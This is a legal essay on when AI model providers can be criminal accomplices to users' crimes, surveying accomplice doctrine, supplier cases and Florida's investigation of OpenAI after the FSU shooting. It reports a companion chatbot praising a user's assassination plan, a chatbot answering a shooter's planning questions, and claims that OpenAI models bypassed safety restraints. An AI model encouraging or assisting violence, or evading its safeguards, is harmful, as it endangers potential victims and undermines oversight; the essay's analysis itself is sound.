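# When providers of general-purpose AI models are accomplices to their users' crimes

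## What makes someone an accomplice to another person's crime

Under the criminal law of accomplice liability, a person who helps or encourages someone else's crime can be held responsible for it. This old area of law developed around lookouts, getaway drivers and people who lend out guns. A newer question is whether it applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, since some of their users commit crimes with the models' help.

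Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a bank. He sends them to several hundred pensioners and empties the accounts of those who type in their passwords. A prosecutor charges him with fraud and considers charging the company whose model wrote the emails. Nobody at the company has met the man or received any of the stolen money. If the company is guilty of this fraud at all, it is guilty as an accomplice (also called an accessory), while the man is the principal, the person who commits the crime itself. The prosecutor has to prove that a principal committed a crime, that the company did something to help or encourage him, and that the people responsible at the company had the mental state (mens rea) the law requires. In a case like this, the first two are fairly easy to prove, and most of the argument is about the third.

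### The crime and the help

An accomplice is guilty only if the principal committed the crime, whether or not the principal is convicted. Under section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a model statute that many American states have drawn on, a court can convict the accomplice even if nobody has prosecuted the principal or a jury has acquitted him, as long as the prosecutor proves that the crime took place.

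A convicted accomplice is guilty of the principal's crime. Under 18 U.S.C. section 2, the federal statute on aiding and abetting, whoever "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as a principal. A company officer convicted of aiding a fraud would therefore be guilty of fraud, not of a lesser offence of supplying tools to fraudsters. Section 27 of the German Criminal Code also bases the helper's sentence on the principal's offence, but requires the court to reduce it.

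The amount of help hardly matters. The main modern decision on section 2 is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Three people went to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired a handgun after him. Because witnesses disagreed about who fired, the government argued that Justus Rosemond had either fired the gun himself or aided the offence of using a gun in a drug deal. Rosemond replied that he had not helped with any gun. The Court held that taking part in the drug deal satisfied the act requirement for aiding the offence, because a person who helps with one part of a crime has helped with the whole crime.

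Words alone are also enough to make someone an accomplice. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites an English appeal for the point that a husband who hears that someone intends to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" has encouraged the murder. Krook compares this with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise", and police later arrested Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook argues that a human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 counted the chatbot's encouragement among the reasons for the crime but did not dwell on Replika's liability. A chatbot has no legal personality and no guilty mind, so it cannot be an accomplice. Any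 accomplice liability would depend on the acts of the people who trained the model, released it, and kept it available to a particular customer.

Failing to stop a crime does not normally count as helping to commit it. Under section 2.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, an omission makes a person liable only if the definition of the offence covers omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. Without that limit, a neighbour who heard a burglary and stayed in bed could be convicted of it. A night watchman, however, has a duty to protect the building, so section 2.06 makes him an accomplice if he looks away so that the burglars can finish. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, finds the same reluctance to impose liability for inaction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of online platforms.

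An AI company's position differs somewhat from the neighbour's. If the company leaves a fraudster's account open, its model goes on writing emails for him, and a prosecutor would call each of those replies an act of help. Regulation may also give the company duties that the neighbour does not have. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026), a German study by legal scholars, prosecutors and computer scientists, notes that criminal courts can use regulatory duties as a reference point, and that the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks.

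### The mental states, from purpose to recklessness

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* defines four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Willful blindness and conditional intent lie between knowledge and recklessness. The differences are easiest to see if the company in the example has a single owner and nothing changes except her thoughts and how she reacts to them.

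She acts with purpose if the fraud is her conscious object, for instance because she takes a share of the stolen money and has tuned the model to imitate banks. Some providers do act with purpose. *Generative AI and criminal law* (Panattoni, 2025) suggests that those who deliberately build and put online a platform for making fake nude images of real people could be accomplices in their users' crimes.

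In another version of the case, she gets no share of the money. After a complaint she reads the man's chats, understands what the emails are for, and keeps his account open because he pays his subscription like any other customer. She does not care whether any pensioner falls for the emails. She has knowledge but not purpose, which is the most contested position on the scale. Knowledge of a result means being aware that one's conduct is practically certain to cause it.

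Suppose instead that an employee warns her that the account looks like bank fraud, and she forbids anyone to open the chats. This is willful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The case was a civil patent suit, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law. The company Pentalpha had copied a rival's deep fryer, choosing a model sold abroad that carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but didn't tell the lawyer that the fryer was a copy. The Court held that a jury could find willful blindness on these facts. It rejected the lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference" to a known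 risk, which did not require any active effort to stay ignorant.

Because willful blindness requires active effort to avoid the facts, an AI company's owner is not willfully blind merely because she never built a system for monitoring chats. She may well be if she switches one off because of what it has begun to show. Knowledge is easier to prove under the *Model Penal Code*, which treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge unless the defendant actually believes it does not. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in *Global-Tech* that willful blindness is not knowledge, however blameworthy, and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. Even on the majority's view, willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge. Where the law requires purpose, proof that the owner avoided the facts does not show that she wanted the fraud to succeed.

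In German law, a person has conditional intent if she sees that a crime is possible and accepts it. The owner now has no particular customer in mind, but she thinks it quite likely that somebody will use the model for bank fraud, and she accepts that as part of doing business. If she saw the same danger but seriously trusted that her filters would prevent it, German law would treat her as negligent at most, and negligent help does not count as aiding.

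In American law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. An owner who releases the model with filters she has never tested, trusting that all will be well, can be reckless even if she has not accepted fraud as a possible result. If she never thought of the danger but should have, she is negligent.

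### How the national rules differ

The table shows how five sets of rules apply to two versions of the owner, one who has read the chats and does not care and one who merely accepts that some customer may commit fraud.

| Rule | Mental state | Knows but does not care | Accepts a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 18 U.S.C. section 2 | Intent to facilitate the crime | Unsettled | Not enough |
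| *Model Penal Code*, section 2.06 | Purpose | Not enough | Not enough |
| Germany, Criminal Code, sections 15 and 27 | Intent, including conditional intent | Enough | Enough in principle |
| France, Penal Code, article 121-7 | Knowledge | Enough | Not enough |
| England, Serious Crime Act 2007, sections 44 to 46 | Intent, or belief that a crime will happen and that the act will help | Enough under section 45 | Not enough |

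The federal rule is the hardest to state precisely, because section 2 doesn't mention the helper's mental state and judges have had to supply the requirement. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula in 1938, writing that the helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". In *Rosemond* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that formula, yet found the necessary intent in anyone who actively takes part in a criminal scheme knowing its extent and character, whether "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". The helper must know about the whole crime charged, and must know early enough to walk away. The Court vacated the judgment against Rosemond because the trial judge had not told the jury about the timing requirement. On this reasoning, an owner who learns of the fraud only after the emails have gone out did not intend to help with those emails, but she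 may have intended to help with any she lets the man write afterwards.

Rosemond, though, was in the car with the drugs, and a supplier usually takes no part in the scheme. In a footnote (FindLaw reproduces all the opinions), the majority mentioned a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and expressed no view on what would prove intent in such a case. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in part, pointed out that the Court's older decisions are in tension, some requiring purpose and others apparently requiring only knowledge. Just Security says more firmly that the helper must act with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, and that knowledge alone is not enough. Hand's formula supports that reading, and a prosecutor would be wise to prepare for it, but *Rosemond* does not settle the question.

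Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code leaves much less room for argument. It requires an accomplice to act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence, so someone who knowingly helps but does not care whether the crime happens is not an accomplice.

German and French law require a less culpable state of mind. Section 15 of the German Criminal Code limits punishment to intentional conduct unless a statute expressly covers negligence, and section 27 punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional unlawful act. Conditional intent satisfies both sections, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain, although German courts are more cautious when the help is an ordinary business service. Article 121-7 of the French Penal Code covers anyone who knowingly, by aid or assistance, made it easier to prepare or carry out the offence. Its text does not require the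 helper to want the crime to happen. The article's second paragraph covers people who give instructions for committing an offence, the kind of help a chatbot's answer most resembles.

England has two sets of rules. Under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, a court can try and punish an accessory as a principal. According to Krook, the accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and know the facts that make it criminal. The Serious Crime Act 2007 adds separate offences that apply even if the principal commits no crime. Section 44 requires intent, and foreseeing that one's act might help is not enough by itself. Section 45 requires only a belief that the offence will happen and that one's act will help it. Section 46 extends this to a person who believes that one or more of several offences will happen but doesn't know which. Of all these texts, section 46 comes closest to describing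 a company that is sure some of its users will commit crimes but could not name the user or the crime. Section 50 gives such a company a defence if it can prove that it acted reasonably in the circumstances it knew of, and the maker of a widely useful product would certainly rely on that defence.

### Companies, their officers and the kinds of provider

The mental state was easy to locate in the example because the owner was the company. In a firm with thousands of employees, the prosecutor must first decide whom to charge. In the United States, the prosecutor can charge the company itself. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), prosecutors charged both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The railroad argued that it should not answer for an employee's acts. The Supreme Court replied, in Just Security's summary,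 that a company acts only through its agents and is criminally liable for crimes they commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. If knowledge is enough for the offence, a company could therefore be liable because one employee knowingly kept a fraudster's account open to protect revenue. The Model Penal Code is narrower. For most ordinary crimes, it makes a company liable only if the board or a senior manager authorised, took part in or recklessly tolerated the offence.

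German criminal law applies only to natural persons, on the theory that a crime involves a conscious decision to break the law and a company has no consciousness. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, the person legally responsible for the company is at risk, rather than the developers who work there. So a German prosecutor has to prove what that person knew and accepted.

What a company's staff can know depends on how the company supplies the model. The Just Security guide divides suppliers into three groups. A creator trains the model and chooses its data and fine-tuning. An operator is a creator that also offers the model through its own interface, where it can monitor conversations and change the model's behaviour. An integrator builds another company's model into its own product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, and can also see what users type and restrict the model's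 replies. A firm that only hosts another company's model can have much the same view of its users as an operator. All of these are providers in the ordinary sense, but the AI Act, as Panattoni sets out, uses "provider" more narrowly for those who develop a system and place it on the market, with separate terms for professional users and distributors.

The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers, can find out that a particular user is planning a particular fraud and close the account. It decides whether to help each time it receives a request, so a warning is relevant to any help it gives afterward. The creator of an open-weight model decides once, when it publishes the model for download, and cannot see what people do with their copies or take those copies back. Anything it learns later comes too late to be the advance knowledge that *Rosemond* requires, at least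 for copies already in circulation. A prosecutor would have to show what the creator knew and wanted on the day of release, when the eventual fraudster was one unknown person among everyone who might download the model.

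## When sellers of tools and services have been liable for their customers' crimes

During Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, several federal appeals courts allowed juries to convict merchants who sold supplies to bootleggers on the sole ground that they knew what the goods were for. The Second Circuit rejected that approach in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Some twenty-two illegal stills were operating near Utica, New York, in 1937 and 1938. Joseph Falcone, a sugar wholesaler, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in a little over six months and sold them to local grocers, who supplied the distillers. Other defendants sold yeast and five-gallon cans. The court assumed that all of them knew where the goods ended up, but still reversed their conspiracy convictions. Judge Learned Hand wrote that to be convicted, a seller must in some sense promote the buyer's venture and "make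 it his own".

The Supreme Court affirmed the result later that year on a narrower ground, in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). It held that someone who sells materials for illegal spirits does not join the distillers' conspiracy if he does not know the conspiracy exists. The government had not argued that any seller conspired with his own buyer, so the Court did not decide whether that was possible.

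In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiring with a doctor who bought its morphine. Direct Sales, a mail-order company in Buffalo, supplied John Tate, who practiced in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which he sold to addicts and dealers. The federal Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 but kept selling lots of 1,000 at a discount. When Tate once ordered 1,100 tablets, it sent him 1,000, told him to order the rest separately, and attached a red sticker suggesting that he consider his future needs and use the discounts.

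*Direct Sales* differed from *Falcone* partly in the goods sold. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law tightly restricted morphine, and the Court compared this with the difference between hunting rifles and machine guns. A seller could tell from a village doctor's huge order for morphine that the doctor was breaking the law, whereas a huge order for sugar would be at most suspicious. Direct Sales had also pushed its product with discounts and mass advertising, in a market where almost all the extra demand had to come from illegal use. In a footnote, however, the opinion allows that a company might not be part of a conspiracy even if it keeps selling to a buyer it knows to be a criminal, provided it does nothing to stimulate the purchases.

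A general-purpose AI model is much more like sugar than morphine, since anyone may subscribe and heavy use is normal. But both cases were about conspiracy, which requires an agreement, unlike aiding and abetting. Hand thought the two were equivalent for a seller, but the Court in *Direct Sales* distinguished them, so its footnote may protect an AI company less than it seems to.

### Backpage and FedEx

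Two more recent prosecutions concerned how much a service company must do for its criminal customers to be liable for their crimes. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage.com, a classified-advertising site that it called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads, and indicted seven of the people behind it. According to the indictment, as Just Security describes it, staff edited explicit offers of sex for money out of ads, then published the ads, and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderation. Managers capped the number of reports the site sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They also tried to win the market in sex ads when a competitor, Craigslist, closed its adult section.

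Prosecutors relied on the Travel Act, which makes it a crime to use interstate facilities with intent to promote or facilitate certain crimes, including prostitution. The defendants were therefore principals in an offence of facilitation, although the intent required is close to that for aiding and abetting. The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and the marketing director, Dan Hyer, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. In 2023 a jury convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey and two other executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst. Lacey was convicted on only one count, of money laundering, and the jurors could not agree on most of the other charges against him. Despite the strong evidence, prosecutors did not persuade the jury that everyone at the top of the company had intended to promote prostitution.

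In 2014 the Justice Department indicted FedEx for distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to do so, because it had delivered for online pharmacies that sold drugs to anyone who filled in a questionnaire. The government alleged that drug regulators and members of Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies even after learning that the people who ran them had been arrested and convicted. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx pleaded not guilty and went to trial in 2016 before a judge without a jury.

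Four days into FedEx's trial, the government asked the judge, Charles Breyer, to dismiss the charges, without giving a reason. Breyer had asked to hear from two Drug Enforcement Administration agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies. He had also reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove what FedEx knew and intended. Because the government dropped the case, no court ruled on whether the knowledge it alleged would have been enough to convict FedEx.

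Just Security attributes the different outcomes to three factors. The first is how specific the help was: Backpage's staff worked on individual ads, while FedEx carried parcels. The second is whom the help served. Advice on disguising a prostitution ad is useful only to someone selling prostitution, but FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The third is whether the company built its business around crime. Backpage designed its features and marketing around it, while online pharmacies were a small fraction of FedEx's business.

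These factors are a sensible guide to what persuades a prosecutor or jury, but they are weaker as a statement of law, because half the comparison rests on a case that was never decided. The last two factors would favor a general-purpose AI company, because most of its customers are law-abiding and it sells them all the same product. The specificity of its help would be harder to defend, because a chatbot answers the user's exact question.

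### Three civil cases

The Supreme Court has since written at length about suppliers, but in civil suits for damages. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They sued under a statute that allows damages against anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but unanimously rejected the claim.

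The Court's main reason for ruling in the companies' favor was that they had treated ISIS like any other user. Their recommendation algorithms matched any content with any user likely to look at it, and the plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court weighed knowledge and help together, so plaintiffs with weak proof of one needed stronger proof of the other. It saw the failure to remove ISIS accounts as inaction, and for inaction it required strong proof of both. The plaintiffs had also identified no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal purposes.

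*Taamneh* interprets a civil statute, but the Court drew its account of aiding and abetting from the common law and cited *Rosemond*, so a defence lawyer in a criminal case can reasonably rely on it. The case helps an AI company less when the company's service is more closely linked to the crime. If a killer had planned an attack in a chatbot conversation, the company could not argue that its service had nothing to do with that particular attack.

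*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) bears more directly on criminal law. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over the misuse of their guns, with an exception for a maker that knowingly violates a law on gun sales or marketing. Mexico relied on that exception, alleging that seven American manufacturers had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales to traffickers for the drug cartels. The Court therefore had to decide what would make a manufacturer an accomplice to a dealer's offence, much as it would in a prosecution.

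Justice Elena Kagan's unanimous opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* reproduces at length, accepted that gun manufacturers know some dealers sell to traffickers, but held that this did not make the manufacturers accomplices. An ordinary merchant is not liable for customers' crimes merely because he knows that some of them will misuse his goods. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, or even the dealers who made them, and Kagan wrote that such a broad claim needs proof of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who then sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no good reason to think that the manufacturers monitored individual dealers.

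Kagan went further and doubted that selling to known rogue dealers, on the same terms as everyone else, could ever count as aiding and abetting without something more. She gave *Direct Sales* as an example of what that might be. This is the best recent authority in favor of a supplier who knows about customers' crimes but does not care. It did not set a rule, though, because the Court found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such knowledge. A prosecutor with one identified user and one identified crime would also avoid much of the Court's criticism of Mexico's complaint. But the prosecutor would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while Mexico lost when it only had to make plausible allegations.

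In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026), the Supreme Court limited contributory liability, the civil doctrine that makes one party answer for another's infringement. It held that a provider is liable only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it. Over about two years, a firm working for record labels had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on its customers' connections. Cox had about six million subscribers, and Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy* reports that it cut off 32 of them for infringement in that time. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court held that supplying a service with knowledge of the infringement was enough for contributory liability, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*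 (2026), but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, 2026). Sotomayor would have kept other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). *Cox* is the weakest of the three as a guide to criminal law. Judges developed contributory copyright liability for civil suits, whereas aiding and abetting a federal crime has its own statute. Nothing in *Cox* limits that statute to inducement and tailored services. The notices also reported past infringement on a connection that a household might share, so Cox learned less from them than an AI provider would from a readable chat about a planned fraud.

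### The Winny case and the Justice Department on neutral tools

Japan's Supreme Court has decided a criminal case about a general-purpose program. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, wrote Winny, a program for sharing files anonymously, and offered it free on his website from 2002. Two users shared games and films through it without permission, and prosecutors charged Kaneko with aiding their copyright infringement. The Kyoto District Court convicted him in 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. The Osaka High Court acquitted him in 2009, reasoning that a software supplier is an accomplice only if he urges people to use the program solely or mainly for infringement.

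In December 2011 the Supreme Court rejected that test as too narrow but upheld the acquittal. It held that a general possibility of misuse is not enough to make a supplier liable. A supplier aids infringement if he publishes the software while aware that someone is about to commit a specific infringement with it, and accepts this. Even if he knows of no such person, he can be liable if it is highly probable that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the software will use it to infringe, and he recognises and accepts that. In both situations, he is liable only if someone then actually infringes.

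Surveys suggested that about 40 per cent of the files on Winny were copyrighted works shared without permission, and the Court found that widespread infringement was highly probable. But Kaneko had repeatedly told users not to infringe, and four of the five justices concluded that he had not recognised and accepted how widespread infringement would be. Under this test, the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would probably not be liable as long as criminals remain a small minority of its users, but it could not count on the same result for a product whose users mostly break the law.

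The U.S. Justice Department's policy gives more weight to what the developer intended. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of its Criminal Division, told a digital-asset industry audience that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. "Merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", he said. Just Security reports that he also called the law "technology neutral", and infers that the department is unlikely to charge AI developers without clear evidence of criminal intent. That is a reasonable reading, but a speech does not bind courts, state prosecutors or the department's next leadership. In April 2026, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026), federal prosecutors were still opposing dismissal of the case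 against Storm, whose service obscures the origin of cryptocurrency. They told the judge that *Cox* did not apply. A jury had convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but deadlocked on two other counts.

### How far the comparison with tools holds

A prosecutor would emphasise that a hosted AI model, unlike sugar, guns or an internet connection, writes a new answer to each request, and that its provider can read the exchange and change the safeguards at any time. A gun maker cannot see how its guns are used after they leave the factory. Cox could disconnect its customers, but it did not write what they sent.

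The model's writing matters mainly as evidence that the company helped with the crime. A company whose model composes a fake letter from a bank cannot argue, as Twitter could, that it only carried what its users had written. Help that specific looks more like Backpage's editing than FedEx's deliveries. It is much weaker evidence of intent. Backpage's editors understood the ads they were cleaning up, whereas a model can answer a fraudster's request before anyone at the AI company has seen it. The Court in *Taamneh* similarly treated recommendation algorithms as infrastructure that worked the same way whatever the content. A tailored answer is evidence of intent if somebody at the company set out to make the model give that kind of help, for example by training it on successful scam letters.

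A company's ability to read a conversation also doesn't mean that it knows what is in it. The ability becomes relevant to intent when an employee reads the chat, or when an automated warning reaches someone who then decides what to do. In rejecting the claim in *Taamneh*, the Court noted that there was no reason to think the platforms had carefully screened content before users uploaded it. That reasoning could count against an AI company that scans requests for signs of crime, even though it does so to prevent crime. A court should be slow to hold the scanning against the company, since a working filter is also evidence that the company did not want the crimes to succeed.

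A company's control over its safeguards shows, by itself, only that the company could have prevented harm. Mexico argued that the gun makers could have policed their dealers and made serial numbers that nobody could remove, and the Court treated both as failures to act. By the same reasoning, a company has not aided its users' crimes merely because it could have stopped them by training its model to refuse more requests.

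Weakening a safeguard is an act, and the company's reasons for it can show intent. A company that relaxes a filter because it blocks novelists' requests is doing ordinary product work, but if it does so because fraudsters are cancelling their subscriptions, a prosecutor could compare the change to the discounts in *Direct Sales*.

### Section 230

Even a prosecutor who can prove intent may be barred by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Section 230 is the main reason American websites are rarely liable for what their users post. It expressly exempts federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors were able to charge the Backpage executives without having to overcome it, and they could likewise charge an AI company with aiding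 a fraud.

State prosecutors are in a weaker position because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, and courts have applied this to criminal charges as well as civil suits. In 2016 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against Ferrer, Lacey and Lacey's co-founder James Larkin because the charges treated them as publishers of other people's ads. Congress responded in 2018 by allowing some state prosecutions for sex trafficking and promoting prostitution, where the conduct would also violate federal law. It made no similar exception for murder, assault or fraud. States prosecute most violent crime in the United States, so whether a prosecutor can charge a company over a killing that a user planned with its chatbot could depend on Section 230.

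Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company depends on who provided the chatbot's text. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composed the text seems to fit that definition, so Section 230 would not protect it from liability for that text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this in 2023 during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, the companion case to *Taamneh*. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the members of Congress who wrote Section 230, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

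Those who favour protection reply that the user supplies the prompt and that the model derives its text from what other people wrote. They add that courts have long protected neutral tools that process other people's material, such as search engines that display extracts from web pages. This argument has some force when a chatbot summarises an article or corrects the spelling in a letter the user drafted. It is much weaker for the bank emails, which the fraudster requested in a sentence and the model wrote in full.

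## Whether an AI provider's knowledge of misuse is enough

The case for convicting an AI provider as an accomplice has four premises:

1. A user committed a crime.
2. The model's output helped the user commit it.
3. The provider knew.
4. Knowing is enough.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a version of this argument in April 2026, when he announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

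### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder, and the court set his trial for October 2026. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that, by Attorney General Uthmeier's account of the chat logs, Ikner asked ChatGPT what gun to use, what ammunition went with it, and when he would find more people on campus. Perry (2026), in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, reports that Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to gain media attention.

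Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, but the state's standard jury instruction requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". But a person who typed the same answers would be guilty only if he understood what Ikner was planning and meant to help. A chatbot cannot have that intent, so the state has to show that somebody at OpenAI did. Uthmeier said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last of these is a question of negligence, which does not make anyone an accomplice to murder.

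The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and staff training materials on threats of violence and on reporting crimes to the police, along with organisation charts and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. These documents would show how the company handled threats in general. The only items on the published list about the shooting itself are OpenAI's public statements and media releases. A prosecutor who wanted to prove particular knowledge of misuse (that someone at OpenAI knew this user was planning this crime) would also need records of whether anyone had looked at Ikner's account before the shooting.

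OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). The company gave the police information about the account after the shooting. It has since told a federal court, in a private civil suit, that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If no employee saw the chats in time, OpenAI has a strong answer to a murder charge.

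Uthmeier later extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students. The suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. If he asked about the body only after the killings, the answer could not have helped him commit them.

In a separate civil case, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted", but it does not accuse anyone of a crime. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the complaint's ten counts. The state could win on negligence without proving that anyone at OpenAI had heard of Ikner. In September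 a federal judge sent the case back to state court, and the state then asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites weak protections for children and incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints.

On 8 September, while the criminal investigation of OpenAI was still under way, Uthmeier also proposed a law under which companies would face criminal penalties if an AI system they own, control or distribute takes part in a crime. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of business in Florida. His office released no bill text and did not say what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). That omission matters more than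 the penalties, because a law that required neither knowledge nor intent would remove the main obstacle to the present investigation but would also punish a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. Legislators will not consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

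### Whether the user committed a crime and the model helped

Accomplice liability requires that the user committed a crime. This is usually the easiest element to prove, but it excludes some of the harms that people blame on chatbots. Uthmeier accused OpenAI of contributing to suicides among children. Suicide is not a crime, so nobody can be an accomplice to it, although Florida punishes deliberately assisting a suicide as a separate offence. A provider is also not an accomplice when a user asks how to commit a murder but never attempts it.

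A company can object, as OpenAI did, that its model did not help because the user could have found the same facts elsewhere. This fails as a general defence because accomplice liability does not depend on whether the principal could have committed the crime alone. In *State v. Tally* (1894), a judge in Alabama learned that his brothers-in-law were riding after a man to kill him, and that someone had telegraphed the man a warning. The judge wired the telegraph operator not to deliver it. Alabama's Supreme Court held that his help counted if it made the killing easier, even if the man would have died anyway. A chatbot's answer about ammunition can likewise be help even though a gun shop would have given the same answer.

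The objection has more force when it is about intent. People ask when a student union is busiest so they can avoid the lunch queue, and a company that gives them all the same answer has not shown that it wants to help the one who is planning a massacre. In the logs that Uthmeier described, the most revealing questions were also not the ones whose answers would most help a gunman. Asking how many victims attract media attention suggests a plan, but the answer doesn't help anyone carry out a shooting. The busy hours could help a gunman choose when to attack, though a question about them suggests very little by itself. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that someone at the company had seen enough of the conversation to understand why the user wanted the useful answers.

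When the only help is information, a company can also invoke the First Amendment. The leading case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a civil suit. In 1993 a hired killer, James Perry, murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following instructions from *Hit Man*, a murder manual that Paladin sold by mail order. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. To get an early ruling on free speech, Paladin conceded for the purposes of its motion that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murder for hire, and had known that they would.

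The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects people who advocate crime in the abstract, unless they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to do so. The court held that this protection did not cover detailed instructions given with the intention of helping murderers. It thought a jury could infer that intention even without the concession, from the book's contents, its marketing and its lack of any real lawful use. But it warned that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability where a publisher merely foresees or knows that people could misuse its information. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

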